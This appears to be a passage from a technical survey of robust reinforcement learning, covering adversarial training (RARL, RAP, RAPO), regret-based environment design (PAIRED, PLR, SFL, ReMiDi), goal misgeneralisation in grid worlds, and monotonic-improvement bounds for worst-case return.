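Alternating updates can fail to converge even in a game with one number per player. If the policy chooses $\theta$ to raise $\theta\omega$ and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to lower it, the equilibrium is at $\theta=\omega=0$. With small alternating gradient steps, the pair circles this point indefinitely. If both players update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium doubles about every 139 updates.

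*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) adds noise to the gradient steps so that training samples from a distribution over network weights. This method tracked equilibria better than ordinary optimisation in simple two-dimensional games.

A robot can also become unstable during training. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs. One of their examples has a single state variable:

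$$x'=2.7x-0.45u-0.15w,\qquad \text{cost}=x^2+u^2-2.07w^2.$$

The controller applies $u=-Kx$ and the adversary applies $w=-Lx$. The controller minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it, with a charge of $2.07w^2$ for its own effort. Each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. If this factor lies strictly between $-1$ and 1, the total cost is proportional to

$$\frac{1+K^2-2.07L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}.$$

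The equilibrium is at $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$. If training starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. The adversary then raises $L$. As $L$ approaches 2.47, the factor approaches 1 while the numerator stays positive, so the cost grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best response, and its updates move $L$ out of the stable region.

A better starting point alone does not solve the problem. At $K=-6.6$, the adversary does have a best response, $L\approx-2.56$, which RARL then holds fixed while it updates the controller. The penalty on the adversary's effort now makes the numerator negative for small enough $|K|$, so the cost falls without limit as $K$ approaches $-2.92$. The controller has learned to exploit this particular adversary, and without it the state would grow by 38% per step.

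Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause these failures. Their remedy is to find the adversary's best response after every controller update, and to start training from a controller that stays stable against the worst disturbance. In this example, any $K$ between about $-8.2$ and $-3.8$ stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between about $-6.66$ and $-4.95$ also withstand the worst disturbance. They proved that, with a small enough step size, this double-loop method keeps the system stable and reaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of controller updates.

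The double loop takes a lot of computation, but it may not always be necessary. In their simulations, one adversary update per controller update also worked from a suitable starting point. They found such starting points by first reducing a standard measure of how strongly the system amplifies disturbances.

The exact failures do not carry over to RARL on robots, where the adversary has a force limit instead of a penalty for effort and the returns are finite. But a robot's policy can exploit a fixed adversary in the same way.

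*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) treats the policy as a leader and the adversary as a follower that responds to it. The policy's gradient then accounts for how the adversary will react, instead of treating the adversary as fixed.

### Adversaries that are too strong

In RARL, the limit on the adversary's force plays a role similar to $\epsilon$ in EPOpt. A higher limit concentrates training on worse outcomes, but if the limit is too high, the policy can't learn. For example, if a block's motor can push with a force of 1 and the adversary can push back with 1.2, no policy can move the block forward. All actions then look equally bad, and the policy gradient gives no useful direction.

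The adversary can get ahead of the policy early in training, particularly when the system is hard to stabilise, even if some policy could withstand it. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that it is easier to learn to topple such a system than to balance it. They warn that an overly strong adversary can make the final policy less robust.

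A tighter limit on the adversary's force helps, but it also protects the policy against a smaller range of disturbances. The Stackelberg method instead changes the adversary's objective, mixing two extreme scenarios so that the task stays difficult but solvable. Adversaries that maximise regret, the subject of the next section, gain nothing from conditions in which every policy fails.

### Policies fitted to one adversary

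A policy can also do well against the adversary it trained with and badly against any other. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or reverses.

An example shows why several adversaries help. Let the wind be $w$, the lean be $d$ and the loss be $(w-d)^2$. Against a constant wind of 1, the best lean is 1, which gives a loss of 0. The same lean gives a loss of 1 in still air and 4 in a wind of $-1$. If each episode has a wind of 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, the best fixed lean is 0, which gives a loss of 1 in either wind and 0 in still air. Adding random noise to one adversary's force at every step does not have the same effect, because the noise largely cancels out over an episode.

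Vinitsky and colleagues tested for this problem by swapping adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against a single adversary scored well against it but far worse against adversaries from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries scored well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

Their method, RAP, starts several adversaries from different random weights and draws one for each episode. PPO updates the policy on all episodes and each adversary only on the episodes it was drawn for. The adversaries perturb the policy's actions by up to a quarter of the maximum action. The table shows mean returns over ten training runs, in tests that combined high friction on some body parts with low friction on others.

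| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries clearly helped on the hopper and HalfCheetah, but hardly on Ant. In separate hopper tests that changed overall mass and friction, policies trained against one adversary scored slightly lower than those trained against none (1,094 against 1,182), while those trained against three scored 2,039. The single-adversary result conflicts with the earlier RARL results. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL's carefully chosen forces may explain the difference.

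Domain randomisation was best on two robots, although it had the advantage of training on the mass and friction ranges used in that separate set. On HalfCheetah, it favoured performance at very low friction over performance in all other conditions. It became the most robust method when friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value instead of 0.1 to 0.9.

The hopper's test returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined as more were added. The total amount of training data was fixed, so each additional adversary left less data for the others. Vinitsky and colleagues could not say why training against a population of adversaries works. A population may approximate an equilibrium in which the adversary randomises between strategies, or it may just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong.

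### RAPO: tilting the values

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) replaces the force-producing adversary with a network that outputs a single number. The method, RAPO, builds on the KL dual derived earlier, which has one unknown, $\beta$, for each state and action. The network outputs its inverse, $\eta=1/\beta$. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to next states with low values.

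Solving for the best $\eta$ at every recorded step would be slow, so a network called AdvNet predicts it. Training also uses an ensemble of $K$ simulators with different physical parameters, and gives each simulator a weight. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded state and action, draw $m$ next states from the ensemble according to its weights. Use the value network to estimate their values $V_1,\dots,V_m$.
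3. Predict $\eta$ with AdvNet and adjust it by bisection, a search that repeatedly halves an interval, to respect the KL budget $\delta$.
4. Compute the worst-case next value
$$v=-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\eta V_i}\Big)-\frac{\delta}{\eta}$$
and the target $y=r+\gamma v$.
5. Update AdvNet to lower the average target, with a penalty for exceeding the budget.
6. Update the policy and the value network with PPO, using these targets.
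7. Recompute the ensemble weights.

An error in $\eta$ changes the result little, because the dual is flat at its maximum. In the earlier example with next-state values of 10 and 0, the best $\eta$ is about 0.114 and the worst-case value is 7.43. An $\eta$ 20% too low gives 7.38, and one 20% too high gives 7.39. Kim and Sreenath prove in general that the loss in value grows with the square of the error in $\eta$.

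The detailed pseudocode in their appendix leaves out the last term, $-\delta/\eta$. Without it, the result in the example is 8.31 instead of 7.43, which is too optimistic for the stated budget. The result also becomes more sensitive to errors in $\eta$. A value 20% too low gives 8.48, and one 20% too high gives 8.13. Yet AdvNet's loss makes more sense without the term, because lowering the target then raises $\eta$ until it reaches the budget. With the term, if $\eta$ starts below the optimum, the same loss pushes it towards zero, where the target falls without limit.

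Kim and Sreenath argue that the dual protects against models between and beyond the sampled ones. But their simulators are deterministic, so each produces a single next state, and tilting can only shift probability among those states. It covers mixtures of the simulators, which can change from step to step, but not a failure that none of the simulators can produce. Kim and Sreenath also prove that the finite ensemble approaches the full parameter range as $K$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt K$.

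Another limitation is that the training episodes use the nominal dynamics. Altered dynamics affect the targets one step at a time, but the robot never spends a whole episode with, say, a heavier torso. So the value network may be inaccurate in states that only a heavier robot reaches.

### Boltzmann weights for three environments

RAPO's ensemble weights have the same exponential form. Let $\rho_k$ be the initial weight of simulator $k$, and let $h_k$ be the average estimated value of the next states it produces. The new weights minimise the weighted average of $h_k$, subject to a KL budget $\kappa$ relative to $\rho$:

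$$w_k=\frac{\rho_k\,e^{-\lambda h_k}}{\sum_j\rho_j\,e^{-\lambda h_j}},$$

where bisection finds the $\lambda$ that uses up the budget. Take three environments with scores of 100, 80 and 40 and equal initial weights.

| Budget $\kappa$ | $\lambda$ | Weights | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0177 | 0.19, 0.27, 0.54 | 62.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.05, 0.13, 0.81 | 48.6 |
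| $\log 3\approx1.10$ | $\infty$ | 0, 0, 1 | 40 |

For the second row, the terms $e^{-\lambda h_k}$ are in the ratio 0.346 to 0.493 to 1. Dividing these numbers by their sum, 1.838, gives the weights. A CVaR objective with $\epsilon=1/3$ would use only the third environment, whereas a small budget gives all three some weight.

Shrinking all the gaps between the scores by the same factor leaves the weights unchanged. If the scores were 100, 99.8 and 99.4, the bisection would find a $\lambda$ 100 times as large and return the same weights. $h_k$ measures the effect of only one simulation step. That effect may be tiny, so small errors in the value network could decide which simulator gets the most weight. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores over time to reduce this noise.

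The chain rule for KL divergence relates the two budgets. The divergence of the joint distribution over simulators and trajectories is the divergence of the simulator weights plus the average divergence of the trajectories. With discounting, a budget of $\delta$ per step adds up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ over an episode, so a budget of 0.01 per step with $\gamma=0.99$ allows a total of 1.

### RAPO on Walker2d and a drone

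Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value, counting 0.8 to 1.2 as in range. With five training runs per setting, RAPO roughly matched PPO in range and kept high returns outside it. PPO's returns collapsed out of range, and domain randomisation only slowed the decline. RARL was unstable and EPOpt was conservative. Raising friction above its nominal value made little difference.

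RAPO also did best out of range on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, though the methods were closer on Ant. All methods had the same number of recorded episodes, but RAPO needed more computation because it also simulated next steps in the whole ensemble. Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 16 simulators raised Walker2d's normalised return from 0.65 to 0.73, but using 32 raised the return only to 0.75.

Removing either AdvNet or the ensemble weighting reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most. The version without AdvNet still tilted the values but used a numerical search with a limited number of iterations to find $\eta$, so that comparison does not test whether tilting helps. Removing both parts removes the tilting but also changes the ensemble weights, so it does not isolate the effect of tilting.

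In the harder test, a simulated drone carried a load on a flexible cable along a looping path. In the in-range tests, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. For the out-of-range tests, Kim and Sreenath used a 0.5 kg load, heavier than the 0.28 kg drone, and a 1 m cable. They also doubled the ranges of the random forces and torques. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the load and its target path.

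| Method | Error in range | Error out of range | Crashes out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO's error out of range was about a third lower than EPOpt's, the next lowest, and it lost almost no accuracy in range. The errors cover only successful episodes, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. PPO's 18.2 cm, for example, excludes the 40% of episodes that ended in a crash. An episode counted as a crash if the drone touched the ground, tilted more than 60 degrees or strayed more than a metre from its target position.

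Crash rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with the stated 20 episodes, which can only give multiples of 5%. The appendix defines a crash but does not explain these figures. The smallest number of episodes that gives all five rates exactly is 100. Kim and Sreenath may have run 20 episodes for each of five training runs, but they do not say so.

The number of episodes matters for the comparison with domain randomisation. With no crashes in 20 episodes, the true crash rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which is above the 12% for domain randomisation. With no crashes in 100 episodes, the upper limit would be 3%.

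## Choosing environments by regret

An adversary that minimises return does best by choosing an environment in which no policy can succeed. Such an environment also makes worst-case return a poor objective, because all policies then have the same worst case. Suppose every policy returns 0 in environment X, while in environment Y policy A returns 10 and policy B returns 2. Both policies have a worst-case return of 0, so the objective does not favour A.

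Regret, the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the policy's own return there, does distinguish them. If 10 is the best achievable return in Y, A has no regret in either environment. B has none in X but 8 in Y, so the maximum regrets are 0 and 8. The minimax-regret objective selects the policy with the lowest maximum:

$$\min_\pi\max_p\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}\eta(\pi',p)-\eta(\pi,p)\Big].$$

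If the best achievable return is the same in every environment, minimising the worst-case regret is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies and two environments. The first policy returns 0 in both environments, and the second returns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Worst-case return favours the first policy, although choosing it means giving up 100 in one environment to avoid losing 1 in the other. Minimax regret favours the second policy, because its maximum regret is 1 and the first policy's is 100.

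They also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the gap between the returns for success and failure is larger than the spread within each. Suppose successes return 80 to 100 and failures 0 to 10. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 20, while failing in a solvable environment means a regret of at least 70. If the gap is too small, a few environments with large returns can determine which policy is chosen. For example, a regret of 100 in an environment where the best possible return is 1,000 outweighs complete failure in one where the best is 50.

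### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so PAIRED, the algorithm Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. A third network generates the environments. One iteration goes as follows.

1. The generator outputs parameters $p$, such as the positions of the walls in a maze.
2. The policy and the antagonist each run several episodes in $\mathcal{M}(p)$.
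3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return minus the policy's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and generator to raise it.

The generator earns nothing for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. If the agents earn more for faster solutions, the generator also has an incentive to start with easy mazes. Suppose the policy fails in two mazes, and the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The short maze gives more regret. Once the policy has learned to solve it, the generator has to find something harder.

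Training yields a minimax-regret policy if it reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and generator together have found their best response to the policy. As with RARL, training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate can also be wrong during training. If the policy and the antagonist both fail in a solvable maze, the estimate is zero, although the true regret is large. In an environment with random transitions, the antagonist's highest return may be due to luck.

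*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct alternative, FARR, which trains a separate policy for every environment whose regret it needs. This requires a lot of computation when each policy takes many episodes to train.

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. Policies trained with PAIRED solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of attempts and the one named Maze in 18%. Policies trained with a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained with domain randomisation solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. The differences were much smaller in simpler test mazes.

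Their hopper experiment is closer to the problem of changed dynamics. The adversary added torques to the hopper's joints, and over 300 iterations its maximum torque rose from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to the hopper's full strength. The return-minimising adversary then drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and its policy coped better with changed mass and friction. But RARL normally uses a return-minimising adversary with a well-chosen force limit, which the experiment did not test.

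### Replaying environments with high estimated regret

A generator is difficult to train because it must place many walls before it receives any reward. Replay methods avoid this by drawing environments at random and keeping the useful ones. In prioritised level replay (PLR), the policy runs in random environments, and a buffer stores those with the highest estimated regret. Training then draws from the buffer, favouring environments with high estimated regret and those not used recently. Robust PLR updates the policy only on environments from the buffer, not on new random ones. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored environments, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret.

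These methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the policy's own episodes. Two estimates are common. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the policy has ever obtained in the environment:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_t\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

Positive value loss (PVL) instead averages the estimated advantages over the episode, counting negative ones as zero. It is high when the policy did better than its value network predicted.

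### Estimates that track something else

Both estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a maze can be solved for a return of 1, but the policy has never solved it and the value network correctly predicts 0. MaxMC is then 0, although the regret is 1. If the policy always solves another maze with the same return but the value network predicts 0.6, MaxMC is 0.4, although the regret is 0. Training would therefore replay the second maze rather than the first.

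In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found this kind of error with a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 random environments, spread evenly over policy success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour environments that the policy had already mastered. PVL was so noisy that it also gave many of these environments high scores. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value network, which has to predict returns from very limited observations.

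Training worked well when sampling was restricted to solvable environments and the score was the exact failure rate, so regret itself was not the problem. Without that restriction, the same score favoured unsolvable environments and performed poorly.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) scores environments by how often the policy solves them, not by estimated regret. If the policy succeeds in a fraction $z$ of its attempts at an environment, the score is $z(1-z)$, which is highest at $z=0.5$ and zero for environments that the policy always or never solves. By default, SFL regularly tests the policy in 5,000 random environments, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random ones.

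To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues tested each policy in 10,000 random solvable environments, then ran it again in the ones where it did worst, to correct for bad luck in the first run. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better in the worst environments. It also beat the replay methods in the worst environments of two sets of grid-world tasks.

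SFL has no minimax-regret guarantee, because a solvable environment in which the policy always fails has the maximum regret but a learnability of zero. The learnability score also assumes that each attempt either succeeds or fails and that transitions are deterministic, so it does not directly apply to tasks such as hopping as far as possible.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that SFL did poorly when they added a key and a locked door to the mazes. PLR with MaxMC or PVL also did very badly. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key and door, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal.

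Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), also uses episodes in which the policy threw away a good position. If transitions are deterministic, an agent can repeat the actions that led to state $s_t$ and then follow the current policy. The best achievable return is therefore at least

$$\max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big].$$

Subtracting $V(s_0)$ gives a lower bound on regret. Suppose an agent starts with an expected return of 0.2, reaches a square where it is 0.9, then turns away and fails. Ignoring discounting, the regret is at least 0.7, even though the agent earned no reward. The method averages such estimates over the episode, looking different numbers of steps ahead.

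The bound fails if the value network's estimates are too high, and an unsolvable maze could then get a high score. MNA therefore gives a score of zero to any maze the policy has never solved. This also excludes solvable mazes that are still too hard for the policy.

With MNA, PLR became the best of the replay methods on the key mazes. A new generator, DEGen, did better than PLR. It builds each maze as the agent explores it, so the generator receives rewards for individual parts of the maze instead of one score at the end. Its advantage grew with larger training mazes, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

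Researchers have not settled on one score. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PVL, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Training can stall even when regret is measured exactly. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1. If the agent turns left with probability $x$, its regret is $2(1-x)$ in the first maze and $2x$ in the second. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at $x=1/2$, where both equal 1.

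If the environments also include ordinary mazes with a reward of at most 0.9, a policy that fails in all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there. Its maximum regret is still 1, so it counts as a minimax-regret policy. An adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the policy has nothing left to learn, so the policy never has to learn the ordinary mazes.

Unknown dynamics can have the same effect. In the earlier switch example, no policy can avoid the 0.45 loss on the first try in both switch positions.

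Beukman and colleagues refine minimax regret by solving a series of games, starting with the ordinary minimax-regret game. The next game excludes the environments the adversary chose in the first and fixes the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur in them. Training then minimises the maximum regret over the remaining environments by changing the policy's behaviour only for other histories. This repeats until no environments remain. The policy keeps its original minimax-regret guarantee, and no step raises the maximum regret over the environments that remain.

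Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several replay buffers. They tested it on simulated robots that had to either walk while a disturbance scaled their motor commands or guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows mean walking returns over ten runs, measured without disturbances once training had finished.

| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
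| HalfCheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Robust PLR had trained mostly on the guessing task. Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to cause the problem, which they note has not been a major issue in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to single out environments like the guessing task. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur in which environments. Beukman and colleagues could check this exactly in their experiments, but doing so may be impractical in larger problems.

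### Goals that matched only in training

A policy can stay competent in a new environment and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead, and keep going there when the cheese is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy pursues a proxy goal that matched the intended one only in training.

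Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call an environment distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal yet fall short of the best return for the intended goal by more than a set amount. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction $d$ of training environments are distinguishing, and that in the rest any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal optimally then loses at most $d$ in average training return.

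Training that only comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return can end with such a policy if $d\le\varepsilon$. With $d=0.01$, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it could lose everything if all later environments are distinguishing. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is likely.

Minimax regret rules this out if the policy can observe which environment it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every environment, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each environment. Its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any later mixture of the same environments, however rare they were in training.

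The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot fully observe the environment. The permitted loss then grows by the difference between the lowest possible maximum regret over all environments and the lowest possible average regret in the later mixture. In the T-maze example, this difference is 1 for a mixture of ordinary, fully solvable mazes. A policy can earn a return of at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the bound guarantees nothing.

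Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing environments.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

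Below these shares, domain randomisation produced policies that were still competent but pursued the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at a share of 1%. ACCEL with exact regret, which a graph algorithm computed for each maze, was robust in all three worlds even at 0.001%, the smallest positive share tested.

The regret-based methods needed about twice as much computing time, but the extra computation does not explain the whole difference in robustness. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion training steps was still less robust at low shares than most regret-based methods with 200 million. That grid world favoured the proxy goal by design, because the policy's input encoded the dish six times and the cheese once. When the input encoded each once, all methods were fairly robust.

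Training on the environments with the lowest returns failed, as the example of environments X and Y suggests. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the replay buffer usually consisted of mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. The resulting policies did badly even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

The regret-based methods need access to distinguishing environments during training, and the reward in those environments must be correct. When the share of distinguishing environments was zero, the methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

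The method also depends on how accurately it estimates regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best achievable return as the highest return so far. The distinguishing environments in this task have many keys but few chests, so the policy rarely achieves a high return by chance and the estimate stays too low. MNA might help, since it can detect regret without a high-return episode, but Mead and colleagues did not test it on goal misgeneralisation.

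## What it takes to guarantee that the worst case does not get worse

Most of the methods so far aim to produce a good final policy but allow the worst-case return to drop during training. Such drops matter if training stops early, or if engineers update a policy that already runs on a robot. Monotonic improvement rules them out by ensuring that a stated measure of performance never falls from one update to the next. The theory is well established for the return in a single environment, but it needs further assumptions for the worst-case return, and some published guarantees are weaker than they appear.

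### One fixed environment

The starting point is the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. It compares an old policy $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$ in the same environment:

$$\eta(\pi')-\eta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in state $s$. The return rises exactly when the advantage of the new policy's actions, averaged over the states it visits, is positive.

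The proof of the lemma sums the terms $\gamma^t[r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)]$ while following the new policy. The values cancel between successive steps, leaving the new policy's return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. The average of $V^\pi(s_0)$ over starting states is the old policy's expected return. Given the state and action, the expected value of each bracket is the advantage.

The earlier walker on its slippery floor has a 1% chance of falling at each step and, with $\gamma=0.99$, a return of 50.25. If a careful step never causes a fall, one careful step followed by the old gait is worth $1+0.99\times50.25=50.7475$, an advantage of 0.4975. A walker that always steps carefully never falls, so it gets this advantage at every step, and the lemma gives a total gain of $0.4975/0.01=49.75$. This brings the return to 100, which matches the value of earning 1 per step forever, $1/(1-0.99)$.

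The lemma cannot guide an update directly, because nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it runs. TRPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visits. The old walker spends only about half of its discounted time upright, so the estimated gain is 25 instead of 49.75. The estimate can also be too high, if the new policy drifts into states that the old one rarely saw and acts badly there. John Schulman and colleagues bounded this error when they introduced TRPO in 2015. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, state the bound as

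$$\eta(\pi')-\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The step size $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the two policies.

For small policy updates, the estimated gain grows in proportion to the size of the update, while the penalty grows with its square. A small enough update in a promising direction is therefore certain to help, provided the advantages are exact. If the walker takes a careful step with probability $x$, the bound is about $25x-19{,}700x^2$, which is positive for $x$ below 0.0013. The guarantee thus covers a change of only about a tenth of a percentage point in the action probabilities, although switching to careful steps altogether would double the return.

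PPO takes much larger steps. It multiplies each recorded advantage by the ratio $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ and clips that ratio to an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio for a good action passes 1.2, that sample contributes no gradient, but updates for other samples can still push the ratio further out because all states share the network's weights. Clipping also acts only on recorded states and actions, whereas $\alpha$ is a maximum over all states. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, $\alpha$ could reach 0.1. With the walker's constants, the penalty would then be 197, about twice the highest possible return. The bound therefore does not guarantee that PPO improves the policy, although PPO often does so in practice.

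### The minimum of several returns

Suppose a policy has a return of 10 in environment 1 and 12 in environment 2. An update trained on environment 1, the worse of the two, raises the return there to 20 but lowers it to 5 in environment 2. The worst-case return falls from 10 to 5 because environment 2 is now the worse one, even though the average return rises from 11 to 12.5 and the TRPO bound may still hold in environment 1.

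A smaller step would have helped. If both returns change in proportion to the step, a fraction $x$ of the update gives returns of $10+10x$ and $12-7x$. The worst-case return rises until $x\approx0.12$, where both environments return about 11.2. It then falls, dropping below its original value of 10 once $x$ exceeds about 0.29.

Once another environment is tied for worst, no further step in this direction is safe, however small. The safe step size depends on how much better the policy performs in the other environments than in the worst one, and robust training tends to close that gap. A guarantee has to limit how much performance can drop in every environment that could become the worst. MRPO, described in the next section, is one attempt to do this for an ensemble of simulators.

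One condition is always sufficient. Write $J(\pi)$ for the worst-case return and $P_\pi$ for a model in which policy $\pi$ attains it. Since the old policy's worst-case return is no higher than its return in $P_{\pi'}$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi',P_{\pi'})-\eta(\pi,P_{\pi'}).$$

In the example, the left side is $-5$ and the right side is $-7$. The worst case cannot fall if the new policy beats the old one in $P_{\pi'}$, the model that is worst for the new policy. This argument doesn't need rectangularity. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a trust-region bound of this kind. The difficulty is that $P_{\pi'}$ depends on the new policy, which the update has not yet chosen.

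### The robust performance difference lemma

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, we can express the gain in terms of the old policy's robust values. Let $\underline V^\pi(s)$ be its worst-case value in state $s$, and define

$$\underline Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\underline V^\pi(s'),\qquad \underline A^\pi=\underline Q^\pi-\underline V^\pi.$$

Now repeat the cancelling sum from the ordinary lemma, but run the new policy in its own worst-case model $P_{\pi'}$:

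$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi',P_{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\,\underline V^\pi(s_{t+1})-\underline V^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is still an equality. The next state comes from $P_{\pi'}$, which is one member of the uncertainty set, so the average of $\underline V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ is at least the minimum over the set. Replacing the average by that minimum turns each bracket into a robust advantage and can only lower the total:

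$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}_{P_{\pi'}},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[\underline A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The worst-case return therefore rises by at least the robust advantage, averaged over the states that the new policy visits under its own worst-case model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) proves the same result for costs, with the inequality reversed.

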